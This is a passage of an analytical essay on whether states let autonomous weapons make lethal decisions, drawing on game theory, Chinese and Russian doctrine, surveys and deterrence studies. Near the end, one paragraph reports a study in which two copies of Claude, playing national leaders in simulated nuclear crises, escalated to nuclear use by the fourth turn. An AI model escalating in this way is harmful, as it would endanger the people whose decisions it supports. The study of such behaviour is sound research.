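The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. In this game, if only one state lets machines decide, it gains an edge in battle but also harms itself, perhaps by shooting down its own aircraft or starting a clash that nobody ordered. It would have done better if both sides had kept people in control. In the prisoner's dilemma, the edge outweighs the harm, so a state gets its best result by being the only one to delegate.

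Let p be the probability that the rival keeps human control. In the stag hunt, a state's average scores are:

Keep control: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Delegate: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Keeping control and delegating have the same expected score when p, the probability that the rival keeps control, is one half. A government that thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to keep control can expect a score of 3.4 from keeping control and 2.8 from delegating. At 30 per cent, the scores are 1.9 and 2.3. The better choice changes with the government's opinion of its rival, even though the weapons are the same.

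That opinion may be wrong. If the rival had meant to keep people in control, the suspicious government delegates needlessly and the rival responds by delegating too. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and each can then cite the other's machines as proof that its suspicion was justified.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government scores 1 + 2p if it keeps human control and 2 + 2p if it delegates to machines, where p is the probability that its rival keeps control. Delegating is better by one point whatever p is, so a government would delegate even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. Reassurance would therefore not help, and only a change in the payoffs would.

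Governments may also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose one sees a stag hunt but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma and will delegate regardless. Keeping control is then the better choice only if a rival that also sees a stag hunt is at least 83 per cent likely to hold back. A modest doubt about how the rival sees the game can therefore leave little room for further doubt about whether it will hold back.

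### Which game is closer to reality

Whether rivals would let machines decide depends mainly on what a state gains by delegating alone, which varies with the target. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma barely apply to a warship's automatic defences, because these take nothing from a rival that doesn't attack. When the targets are bridges and barracks, a state that delegated alone would make more errors and gain almost no advantage, because human approval takes so little useful time. This resembles the stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma fits best where machines fight machines at close range, as when two drone swarms meet and the slower one may be destroyed within the first minute.

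Militaries also have selfish reasons to keep control of their weapons. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) point out that no leader wants weapons that are unreliable, unpredictable or open to hacking. They think this worry may be even greater in China and Russia, where political culture emphasises centralised control. Peacetime decisions about most weapons therefore look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma better describes the position of a government that is losing a war, because it may accept risks it would have refused a month earlier.

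Both games also leave out the possibility that a state changes its choice later. Morgan and colleagues recommend that the United States build weapons that normally wait for a person to authorise each use of lethal force. Some could also operate under supervision or alone, so that American forces could match an adversary that began using full autonomy. A state that can switch soon after its rival does loses less from having kept human control alone. If the score for that outcome in the stag hunt rises from 1 to 1.5, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also keep control falls from 50 per cent to 33.

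A quick response can also change the prisoner's dilemma. If the lone delegator's head start lasts only a day, its score might fall from 4 to 2.5, while the surprised state gets 1.5. Keeping control then scores at least as well as delegating whenever the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to keep control too, which makes the game a stag hunt. But in a surprise attack, one day could decide the war. Outsiders also can't tell which way such a switch is set, so a hedge that reassures the weapon's owner may alarm its rival.

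Secrecy makes it harder to guess whether a rival would let machines decide. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023), a Marine Corps reserve captain, describes the United States and China as caught in a security dilemma, in which the steps each takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the dilemma is worst in a "doubly dangerous" world, where attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Autonomous weapons may be unusually hard to tell apart in this way, because a drone that guards an airfield can run the same software as one that hunts targets across a border. Sacks nevertheless observed in 2023 that both countries had been hesitant to field fully autonomous lethal weapons.

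### Three motives for delegating

Hill and Gerras (2024), in the last of their War Room essays, expect Russia and China to push hard for machines that make lethal decisions independently. They say "simple game theory" supports this prediction, because both countries will fear an American technological lead, and that fear will probably outweigh any reservations they share with the West. They don't specify the payoffs, but the reasoning is sound if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, the large American programme they recommend could help cause the behaviour they predict. They also want arms control, and argue that a country without such weapons would have no say in negotiating it.

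Their first motive is demographic. Working-age populations in Russia and China are shrinking, and machines can make up for missing recruits. A Russia specialist whom the RAND team interviewed in 2018, before Russia's losses in Ukraine, said that the outlook to 2035 was "not a catastrophe" but that Russian planners were thinking creatively about the limit on manpower. The motive is real, but it applies just as well to South Korea and Taiwan, democracies with some of the world's lowest birth rates. It is also mainly a reason to use uncrewed machines, whose strikes a remote operator can still approve. A shortage of people threatens human control only when an army has more drones than its operators can attend to.

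The second motive Hill and Gerras identify is a government's fear of its own army. Soldiers can stage a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. Human reviewers are valuable to a democracy because they might refuse, which is also why they are dangerous to a dictator. Morgan and colleagues describe a similar incentive in Russia, where a more robotic force would concentrate power and ease worries about disloyal or incompetent soldiers in the lower ranks. Of the three motives, only this one depends on the type of regime. But it is strongest for machines that a ruler might use at home, and a ruler who fears his generals must still choose which of them will command the machines.

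The third motive is fear of the United States, for which Chinese documents give some evidence. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, quotes the official defence white paper of July 2019, which warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap in technology. She reports that Chinese strategists closely examine American plans when making their own. Democracies can fear a stronger rival too, but this fear makes China's willingness to delegate lethal decisions to machines depend partly on how willing Chinese officers believe America is. In 2026, an analyst in Beijing could read about a new American command for autonomous warfare and about the Pentagon's quarrel with a company that would not let its model run lethal autonomous weapons. That analyst could easily conclude that Washington had already decided to delegate.

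### How Party control cuts both ways

The Chinese Communist Party controls its armed forces more closely than most governments do. Ideological training and surveillance are constant in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and Xi Jinping has used anti-corruption campaigns to purge its senior ranks. Morgan and colleagues find it hard to imagine such a party willingly handing decisions to computers that might produce answers it dislikes. They cite two Chinese chatbots that the authorities quickly shut down in 2017 after they generated replies that they did not love the Party. Chatbots differ greatly from weapons, but officials who dislike surprises have reason to be wary of unpredictable behavior in either.

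The same distrust of junior officers may also lead a party to prefer a weapon programmed by headquarters over a lieutenant who might hesitate or improvise. Morgan and colleagues think the PLA's aversion to delegating authority downwards could make it more likely to field highly autonomous systems as the technology becomes more reliable. They expect it to keep even these systems within set limits and under close supervision. They think Chinese generals will probably ask whether a machine or an indoctrinated soldier would carry out orders more reliably.

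These two pressures need not cancel out, because they affect different decisions. Beijing has good reason to let only a few senior people decide whether to open fire on an American ship, since a mistake could start a war. Once a war had begun, it could let machines choose among targets in an area that headquarters had marked out, and so rely less on the judgment of officers nearby. Jamming would make this harder, because a weapon that takes its orders from headquarters must either stop or carry on alone when it loses contact, and its designers have to choose which in advance.

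Chinese military writers disagree about how much machines should decide. According to Morgan and colleagues, an article featured by the defence ministry argued that real war is more complex than Go and that machines may not master the art of command for some time. It also called AI an "indispensable digital staff officer" that could help set the timing and direction of an operation. Other writers would give machines more authority where speed matters most, especially in cyber operations. These views date from before 2019, when the best software was far weaker, and the same writers may be more confident in it now.

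Governments that centralise control do not always distrust computers. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model called RYAN to estimate Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Morgan and colleagues cite intelligence archives according to which the KGB and military leaders would have advised a pre-emptive nuclear strike if the figure had fallen below 40 per cent. RYAN only supported decisions, and people would still have had to order the strike. But Soviet leaders, who trusted almost nobody, were prepared to base that decision on RYAN's calculations, which also increased their fear of an American attack.

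### What China says and builds

China has called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. Under the definition it gave at United Nations talks in April 2018, a weapon must be lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. An American destroyer with its defences on automatic falls outside this definition because the crew can turn them off. A drone that circles until it finds a radar and then dives on it would also be legal if it did not learn as it flew.

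Kania notes that no military appears to want a weapon it cannot stop, and she reads the proposal as an attempt to side with supporters of a ban while China develops a broad range of autonomous weapons. Morgan and colleagues are less sure, questioning whether Beijing's humanitarian concern is sincere but allowing that the definition may show which weapons China itself intends to forgo. Under either reading, the PLA could still field weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

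China's behaviour under earlier treaties offers a little more evidence. According to Morgan and colleagues, China stopped producing a laser weapon that permanently blinded people after it signed the 1995 protocol against such weapons, though it went on to develop lasers that reportedly blind people temporarily. It never signed the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and openly makes both. Chinese forces have thus shown more restraint where China had signed an agreement than where it had not. The agreements may be only partly responsible, because governments tend to give up weapons they can do without.

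China's rules for its own forces are harder to find. In 2020, Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to Directive 3000.09. The Belfer Center's more recent *Code, Command, and Conflict* finds that the United States, Britain and India have published similar principles for military AI, while China has not formalised any. China's position paper at the United Nations calls for safety and control in general terms. The PLA could have strict rules that it keeps secret, or it could have none. Foreign planners who have to guess will probably assume it has none, so China's silence may make other countries trust it less than its actual practice deserves.

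The evidence about Chinese weapons is suggestive but old. Morgan and colleagues, who finished their research in 2018, knew of no fully autonomous Chinese weapon in service or under development, but thought a software change could let some existing weapons operate without a person. Two years later, Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded what its dictionary calls an "AI weapon", one that finds, distinguishes and destroys targets automatically. She quotes a senior Chinese missile designer who promised that future cruise missiles would let commanders control them in real time or "use a fire-and-forget mode". If such missiles are now in service, photographs of them would not show which mode their crews use.

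China's drone exports are another source of suspicion. In October 2019 Chinese diplomats at the United Nations said that a binding agreement was needed to prevent "automated killing by machines". The following month Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including targeted strikes. Kania thinks he probably meant a Ziyan product. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a drone can do, and even weaker evidence of what the PLA lets its own drones do.

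### What Russia says and builds

Russia does not claim to want a ban. Like the United States, it opposed a new treaty when Morgan and colleagues wrote, though it had acknowledged that people should exercise some supervision over military AI. Its longest experience is with defences that must act too quickly for a person to decide. In 1978 the Soviet Union became the first country to build an active protection system for armoured vehicles, which detects an incoming missile or grenade and destroys it before it hits. Later versions, like a warship's defences, have to run fully automatically because there is so little time. Russia's S-400 air-defence system can also detect and target aircraft by itself.

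Russia's attacking robots were much less advanced. Most were still under remote control in 2018, and the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank, reportedly performed poorly in tests in Syria. The arms maker Kalashnikov claimed to have built a gun module that used neural networks to identify targets and decide whether to engage them, but this was a manufacturer describing its own product. Russia's military-industrial committee wanted 30 per cent of the country's military equipment to be robotic by 2025. Even if Russia had met that target, that would be little evidence that it let machines make lethal decisions, because a remotely piloted robot is still under human control.

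Russia's Status-6 is more troubling. This nuclear-armed underwater drone would wait near a coastal city or an aircraft carrier for a remote signal to attack. A person decides when to send the signal, but Morgan and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably recall the drone after launch, because underwater communication is so difficult. Russia's willingness to build it suggests a high tolerance for losing control of a weapon after a human has made the decision, but does not show that Russia would let the drone decide when to attack.

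### Democracies that delegate

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* counts more than 100 countries in favour of a ban on developing lethal autonomous weapons. The major military powers it lists as not supporting one are the United States, Britain, India, South Korea, Israel and Russia. All but Russia are democracies, though democracies would be expected to hold back if regime type determined which countries let machines make lethal decisions. However, a government can oppose a treaty without planning to use the weapons, perhaps because it expects others to cheat.

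Democracies' own practice does not fit the pattern well either. American rules already let machines fire in defence of a crewed ship, and the government spent part of 2026 fighting for the freedom to go further. Israel has used the Lavender and Gospel systems to produce targets in Gaza, although it disputes reports that people reviewed targets in 20 seconds. Ukraine has made increasingly autonomous drones central to its defence against invasion, though most still need a pilot. The Belfer Center describes a clear American shift towards deregulation in 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on safe AI and replaced it with one aimed at global dominance in AI.

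The democracies that have gone furthest in letting machines make lethal decisions were mostly at war or preparing for one against a capable enemy. Danger therefore seems to explain willingness to delegate these decisions at least as well as regime type does. This inference rests on a handful of cases, and all of these countries also have advanced technology industries, without which they could not have delegated much, whatever the threat.

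Democracies also reveal more than their rivals about what they delegate to machines. Journalists found soldiers willing to describe Lavender, and the Pentagon publishes its directive and has to answer senators who dislike it. A Chinese officer who spent 20 seconds on a target would be unlikely to tell a journalist. A count of known cases would therefore make democracies look more willing to delegate, relative to their rivals, than they are.

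Regime type probably matters most outside government, among campaign groups and companies. Morgan and colleagues found no major Chinese group like the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and thought it hard to imagine a large Chinese AI company refusing an important military contract if the government pressed it to accept. In the United States, Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Companies can delay and embarrass an American government, but they have not yet stopped it, because the Pentagon found other suppliers each time.

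Morgan and colleagues studied whether potential adversaries would match American self-restraint and, if not, whether restraint would put the United States at a disadvantage. China and Russia did not appear to share American ethical concerns, but the researchers found no specific weakness in any of the three countries' ethical or cultural limits that an opponent could exploit. This counts against the confident version of the fourth premise, that a ruthless rival is already taking advantage of American scruples. However, the finding is eight years old, and the researchers warned at the time that the technology was advancing quickly.

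### Whether the public would go along

A democracy's restraint depends partly on its voters, and most Americans say they want a person to decide. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,200 adults in March, 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Only 29 per cent thought AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, while 57 per cent thought they should not. In a poll memo published by the think tank ITIF (2026), 49 per cent supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 per cent favoured deployment.

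More Americans support developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons when asked to suppose that other nations have developed them first. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 39 per cent supported developing the weapons and 48 per cent opposed it, Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. In that scenario, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent. Strong support roughly doubled, to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

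The RAND team found a larger shift in its online survey of about 2,500 Americans. When respondents imagined US forces losing a battle to an enemy without autonomous weapons, 40 per cent thought it ethical to use them and 36 per cent did not. When the enemy was winning with autonomous weapons, 67 per cent approved and 13 per cent did not. This 27-point rise is nearly twice Gallup's 14, perhaps because RAND asked about using the weapons in a losing battle rather than just developing them.

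Both surveys appear to have shown the two versions to the same people, who could see the contrast and may have adjusted their answers to it. A true experiment would instead have randomly assigned each person to see only one version, so that any difference between the groups must come from the wording or from chance.

In a 2016 experiment with 1,043 Americans, Michael Horowitz found that support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when people heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them, or that the weapons were needed to protect American troops. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that 55 per cent of Americans opposed such weapons, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that some of his prompts told people to assume the weapons would work better than the alternatives or protect troops.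 Horowitz defended the design in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) on the grounds that he was testing whether context changes attitudes, which requires giving people some context. His experiment shows that opposition can weaken, but not how many people would oppose the weapons if nobody had told them what to assume.

A newer experiment, *AI on the Battlefield?*, repeated the test on 2,500 Americans who knew more about AI. Telling people that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons again raised support, but so did telling them that allies were. Fear of attack cannot easily explain the effect of allies. Some respondents may have concluded that a weapon was acceptable if friendly countries were building it, or may have disliked falling behind anyone. If so, democracies could weaken one another's restraint even without pressure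 from China.

Public support for autonomous weapons may depend less on who the enemy is than on what weapons it has. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent had no significant effect, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed opinions in similar ways across the four countries. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

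*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, including China, even though the question described a defensive system. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest was between people in the same country. Support was relatively high in both China and Taiwan, so living under a dictatorship cannot fully explain high support.

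Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who worried more about AI in general were slightly more supportive of its military use, by a tenth of a point for each extra point of worry on a seven-point scale. They had predicted the opposite. They offer the security dilemma as one explanation, since people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want their country to face it unarmed. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, distrust of Russia also went with slightly more support. They also suggest that worried people may simply see AI as important. A single survey cannot establish which attitude caused the other.

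Older polling weakens the claim that people in authoritarian states are naturally more willing to let machines decide. In a 2018 poll publicised by Amnesty International, which campaigns for a ban, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents and 59 per cent of Russians opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. Chinese opinion may have changed since, or the newer questions may have made the weapons sound more acceptable. People in China and Russia may also be careful about what they tell pollsters, and their governments can more easily ignore public opinion.

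Taken together, Americans' survey answers look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. About three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats told the Program for Public Consultation that their country should work towards a treaty, and in *AI on the Battlefield?* competition from other countries did not change support for international cooperation. In the RAND survey, almost 70 per cent objected to missiles that hunt and destroy targets without human authorisation. Many people seem to want everyone to hold back but refuse to be the only ones who do. Their consent to delegation would then depend on what they believed about the enemy. Most of that information would come from their own government, which would draw much of it from intelligence they could not check.

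## Whether a promise of human control weakens deterrence

Rivals also have to guess how a democracy would respond to an attack. A rival that expects the democracy to have a person approve each strike may think that the response will come too late or that the person will refuse. It may then try an attack that it would otherwise have thought hopeless. If so, human control could weaken deterrence before any fighting starts, even if the rival has guessed wrong.

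### Capability and will

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the losses or risks from an attack would outweigh the gains, a definition Sacks takes from the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke. The defender has to convey that it has both the capability and the will to respond. Sacks focuses mainly on extended deterrence, which protects an ally instead of the defender's own territory. Will is usually harder to convey in that case, because an attacker can easily doubt that one country would fight for another.

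A small model with illustrative numbers shows how capability and will combine. An attacker gains 10 if nobody responds and loses 30 if the defender does. Let q be the attacker's estimate of the chance of a response. The attack is then worth, on average,

10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q

This is positive when q is below 25 per cent, so the attacker attacks below that figure and holds back above it. A response requires both capability and will, so q is the product of the two. If the attacker estimates capability at 0.8 and will at 0.3, q is 24 per cent and deterrence fails. Raising the estimate of will to 0.4 brings q to 32 per cent, and deterrence holds.

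Human approval could lower either factor. An attacker might expect its troops to be under cover before anyone approved a strike on them, and so estimate capability at 0.6 instead of 0.8. With will at 0.4, q would fall to 24 per cent. If the attacker expected officers or ministers to refuse approval, it would lower its estimate of will instead. These small changes matter only near the threshold. A defender with 0.9 for both factors has a q of 81 per cent, and would still deter if its capability fell to 0.5.

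A defender near the threshold can also restore deterrence without removing anyone from the decision. If its response would inflict a loss of 60 on the attacker instead of 30, the threshold falls from 25 per cent to about 14. Halving what the attacker could gain, perhaps by fortifying the border, has the same effect. Strategists call the first approach deterrence by punishment and the second deterrence by denial.

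An attacker would also be unwise to rely on a peacetime promise. Americans become much more willing to use autonomous weapons when they imagine losing to an enemy that has them, and American rules already allow some machines to fire by themselves.

### Tying hands

A defender whose will is in doubt can try to give up its freedom to back down, for example by having its leader stake their reputation on a public threat. The political scientist James Fearon called this *tying hands*, and distinguished it from *sinking costs*, which means paying in advance to show resolve. The United States sank costs in 1961 when it sent an Army brigade to West Berlin, so that a Soviet attack on the city would have to go through American soldiers.

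The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. An opponent who sees this has to swerve or crash.

A weapon that fires by itself seems to commit a leader to a threat more firmly than any promise. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a computer will carry out a threat even when doing so would be ruinous, unless somebody programs it to take that into account. But leaders still have to build the system and switch it on, and they may keep a way to override it.

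The Soviet Union came close to such a weapon with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Its sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the system could not reach the leadership, the system gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites Dead Hand as a credible commitment that almost nobody could have overridden once it was triggered. That description fits a fully automatic system better than one that leaves the launch to an officer, who could refuse. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

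### An automated threat against Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They gave British respondents a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

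In one version, people control the launch. In the other, Russian AI systems launch automatically when early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system is on.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
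| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the believed chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 points | Up | None (about 39 per cent either way) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the believed chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant effect |

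In the first experiment, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent when the threat was automated. The later experiments were a harder test because Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

The politicians thought a nuclear strike equally likely in both versions but were less willing to risk one when a machine controlled it. The simple model above can't explain this, because in it only the estimated chance of a response matters. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with. Or they may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

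The effects were modest. In the first experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent of the public supported defying the threat, whichever version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to raise British support for military spending and for keeping the country's nuclear weapons. They found no significant change, perhaps because any Russian nuclear threat had already pushed opinion about as far as it would go.

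Respondents also knew that the system existed and was on, which a real government would not know. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a state could bluff and would be unlikely to show its enemy the source code. They think that a state's claim to have such a system could still deter an enemy that saw a reasonable chance it was true.

The experiments' main weakness as evidence for the argument about democracies is that they tested the opposite situation. An aggressor automated its threat, and people in a democracy became more willing to back down. The experiments did not test whether Russian officers would fear a NATO threat less because a person controlled it. The results give democracies a reason to prepare for automated threats, but they are only indirect evidence that democracies would gain by making such threats themselves.

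Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch incredibly dangerous because the system could malfunction, an enemy could hack it, and officers could trust it too much. They advise NATO countries to avoid it even if it would give them an advantage in a crisis.

### From nuclear threats to conventional ones

Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional war to future research, but there is reason to expect a smaller effect there. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out could destroy the country that made it. Automation addresses this doubt. NATO would run far less risk by firing on tanks that had already entered Estonia, so an attacker has less reason to doubt that it would. If the attacker already puts the probability that NATO has the will to fire at 0.9, automation can raise it by at most 0.1.

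In one respect, though, a threat to use automated conventional weapons should be easier to believe than a threat of automatic nuclear war, which no government can convincingly demonstrate. A navy can invite foreign observers to watch its drones sink target ships.

Horowitz doubts that many leaders want to commit themselves in advance, because they prefer to control escalation themselves. Countries that fear losing their nuclear forces to a surprise attack, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, should be the most tempted to automate them. The United States has less to gain from automation because it is more confident that its forces would survive. This is a prediction from theory, as Horowitz stresses that there is little evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

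He also describes how fast conventional weapons could make nuclear war more likely. A country that fears a rapid defeat might plan to launch its nuclear weapons on the first warning of an attack, or authorise commanders in advance to use them. A NATO force that fired within seconds might therefore deter a Russian invasion but also encourage Moscow to loosen control of its nuclear weapons.

### Four autonomous blockades

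During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships blockaded Cuba. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a thought experiment by Horowitz in which those ships carry autonomous weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that breaks the blockade. If Moscow had believed the weapons were programmed this way, Soviet captains would have had to choose whether to start a war. But Moscow might have thought the Americans were bluffing.

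Sacks considers a similar case in which a defender sets up a naval blockade of autonomous weapons, leaves them permanently in autonomous mode and programs them to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. An enemy fleet with human crews approaches. The outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has convinced the enemy that they do.

| | The enemy is convinced | The enemy is not convinced |
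|---|---|---|
| The weapons are predictable | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| The weapons are unpredictable | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

In tripwire deterrence, both sides know where the line is and what will happen to a ship that crosses it. Sacks considers this the most stable case. A tripwire bluff looks the same to the enemy, but the defender has not tested the weapons or has tested them with mixed results. The bluff works only until the enemy finds out, and an enemy that suspects a bluff has a reason to test it.

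In single-side uncertainty, the weapons work but the enemy doesn't know it, perhaps because the defender tested them in secret. The fleet may sail into a blockade that its commander would have avoided if convinced it would work. This could easily happen with a new technology. Horowitz cites survey research from almost a decade ago in which soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. People who distrust their own side's drones may also underestimate an enemy's.

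In brinkmanship deterrence, neither side knows what the weapons will do. The enemy may turn back out of fear, and Sacks acknowledges that unpredictability can sometimes deter. But the weapons may also fail to stop the enemy's fleet, or fire on a ship that never crossed the line.

The simple model shows why firing on the wrong ships is so damaging. Let r be the chance that the weapons hit a ship that stays outside the line. If a hit costs 30 either way, staying outside costs 30r on average, and the enemy does better by crossing when

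q < 0.25 + 0.75r

If the weapons never fire by mistake, r is zero and the threshold is still 25 per cent. If r is 0.4, the threshold rises to 55 per cent, so weapons that stop half of the crossing ships no longer deter. Ships can avoid the danger by sailing away, but two armies on a land border cannot move so easily.

Sacks therefore recommends testing autonomous weapons openly, so that rivals can see how reliable they are. He recognises that this conflicts with military secrecy, because an enemy that watches a test may learn how to defeat the weapon. The enemy could also exploit the rule that the drones attack anything within five kilometres, by sending a ferry full of civilians across the line and filming the attack. A crew might recognise the trick, but a perfectly predictable machine would fire.

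China may not want to be so open. Sacks cites a 2013 report by the PLA's Academy of Military Science which argued that unpredictability strengthens deterrence. Russia's understanding of deterrence also differs from the Western one. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) describes "strategic deterrence" in Russian doctrine as continuous military and non-military pressure, in both peace and war. It warns that AI systems built on such different assumptions could misread each other's signals. Washington might see switching a blockade to autonomous mode as defensive, while Moscow might see it as preparation for an attack. Misreading the other side's intentions in this way can lead to inadvertent escalation.

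### Reassurance

A threat deters only if the opponent expects to be safe when it complies. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, draws this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), she argues that autonomy and speed may make a threat more credible but weaken the reassurance that should come with it. An opponent that backs down at the last minute needs to know that someone can call off the strike, and doubt about this may be enough to undermine the reassurance.

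A person in control can wait for a ship to turn round, ask its captain what he is doing or recall an aircraft. In the model, these actions keep r low. When q is 32 per cent, deterrence holds only if r is below about 9 per cent. A defender whose threat is barely credible therefore has the greatest need to avoid looking as if it might attack anyway, but it is also tempted to automate because its threat is weak.

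Promises of human control are hard to verify because outsiders can't see which mode a weapon is in. Lonergan also notes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means. A democracy that wants credit for restraint may have to demonstrate it over many encounters, for instance by holding fire when an opponent comes close.

More credible threats do not always make leaders more cautious. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In the game between two copies of Claude, both had strong records of carrying out their threats. Each treated the other's threats as credible and responded by escalating. The game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, one of the fastest results in the tournament. One pairing of identical models is weak evidence about governments,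 but it illustrates political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's older objection that credibility can embolden leaders as well as restrain them.

### NATO's uncrewed zone

NATO is trying to build a conventional deterrent of this kind on its border with Russia. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, a US Army planner, led the development of the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. In *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), he says he fears that Russia might seize territory before the alliance could decide collectively, then use nuclear threats to keep it.

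The plan is for a border strip with few or no soldiers. Sensors would detect an invading force, cheap drones would disrupt it, and longer-range weapons would destroy what was left. This is deterrence by denial, since it aims to stop Russia from gaining anything.

Arab News reported in January 2026 that General Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, had described an "automated zone" of sensors, drones and robots. NATO has promised to keep people in control of the zone, and Lowin said that they would make the final decisions on the use of force, according to RBC-Ukraine. But member countries still differ over whether autonomous sensors may fire weapons, Brigadier Chris Gent of NATO's land command told Defense News in an interview that C4ISRNET (2026) also carried. Janes (2026) reported that the alliance planned to test passing targeting data across a border to another country's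 weapons for the first time at the end of 2026.

Rosenberg thinks the plan's biggest obstacle is industrial, because NATO countries cannot yet make enough cheap drones or replace them quickly enough. He also lists "autonomy authorities", the rules on what machines may do by themselves, among the unsolved problems, but he considers them solvable. His assessment suggests that human approval is not the plan's main weakness.

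The political decision is also likely to take much longer than the military one. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to approve a strike, but the allied governments need two days to agree that an incursion is an attack. Removing the officer would save only two minutes out of just over two days. The Strategist's *How NATO can regain initiative on its eastern flank* (2026) attributes Russia's advantage in provocations short of war to slow allied decisions rather than military weakness. Responses to drones have a similar problem. DroneXL (2026) reports that General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, has proposed greater flexibility to the alliance's 32 ambassadors, and that a NATO official wants members to drop their national restrictions.

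A country's willingness to let machines make lethal decisions is therefore different from its willingness to fight. Estonia could require a soldier to approve every shot and still be certain to resist an invasion, while another ally could own fully autonomous weapons and hesitate for a week before switching them on. A Russian planner who doubts that the United States or France would fight for a Latvian town learns little from knowing whether a soldier or a program decides to fire.

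Replacing soldiers with machines may increase that doubt. The American brigade in West Berlin was a convincing signal because an attack would have killed Americans, and Washington could hardly have ignored their deaths. A government can more easily ignore the loss of a few hundred drones. Rosenberg says the zone will supplement NATO's existing forces on the eastern flank, which should preserve some of the signal that soldiers provide.

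Automation could speed up the political decision only if governments left the weapons armed and switched on before a crisis. That would commit them to a response in advance, but they would also have to accept that a machine might fire at a stray drone over Latvia in peacetime, when people could be living where the wreckage falls.

### What allies will accept

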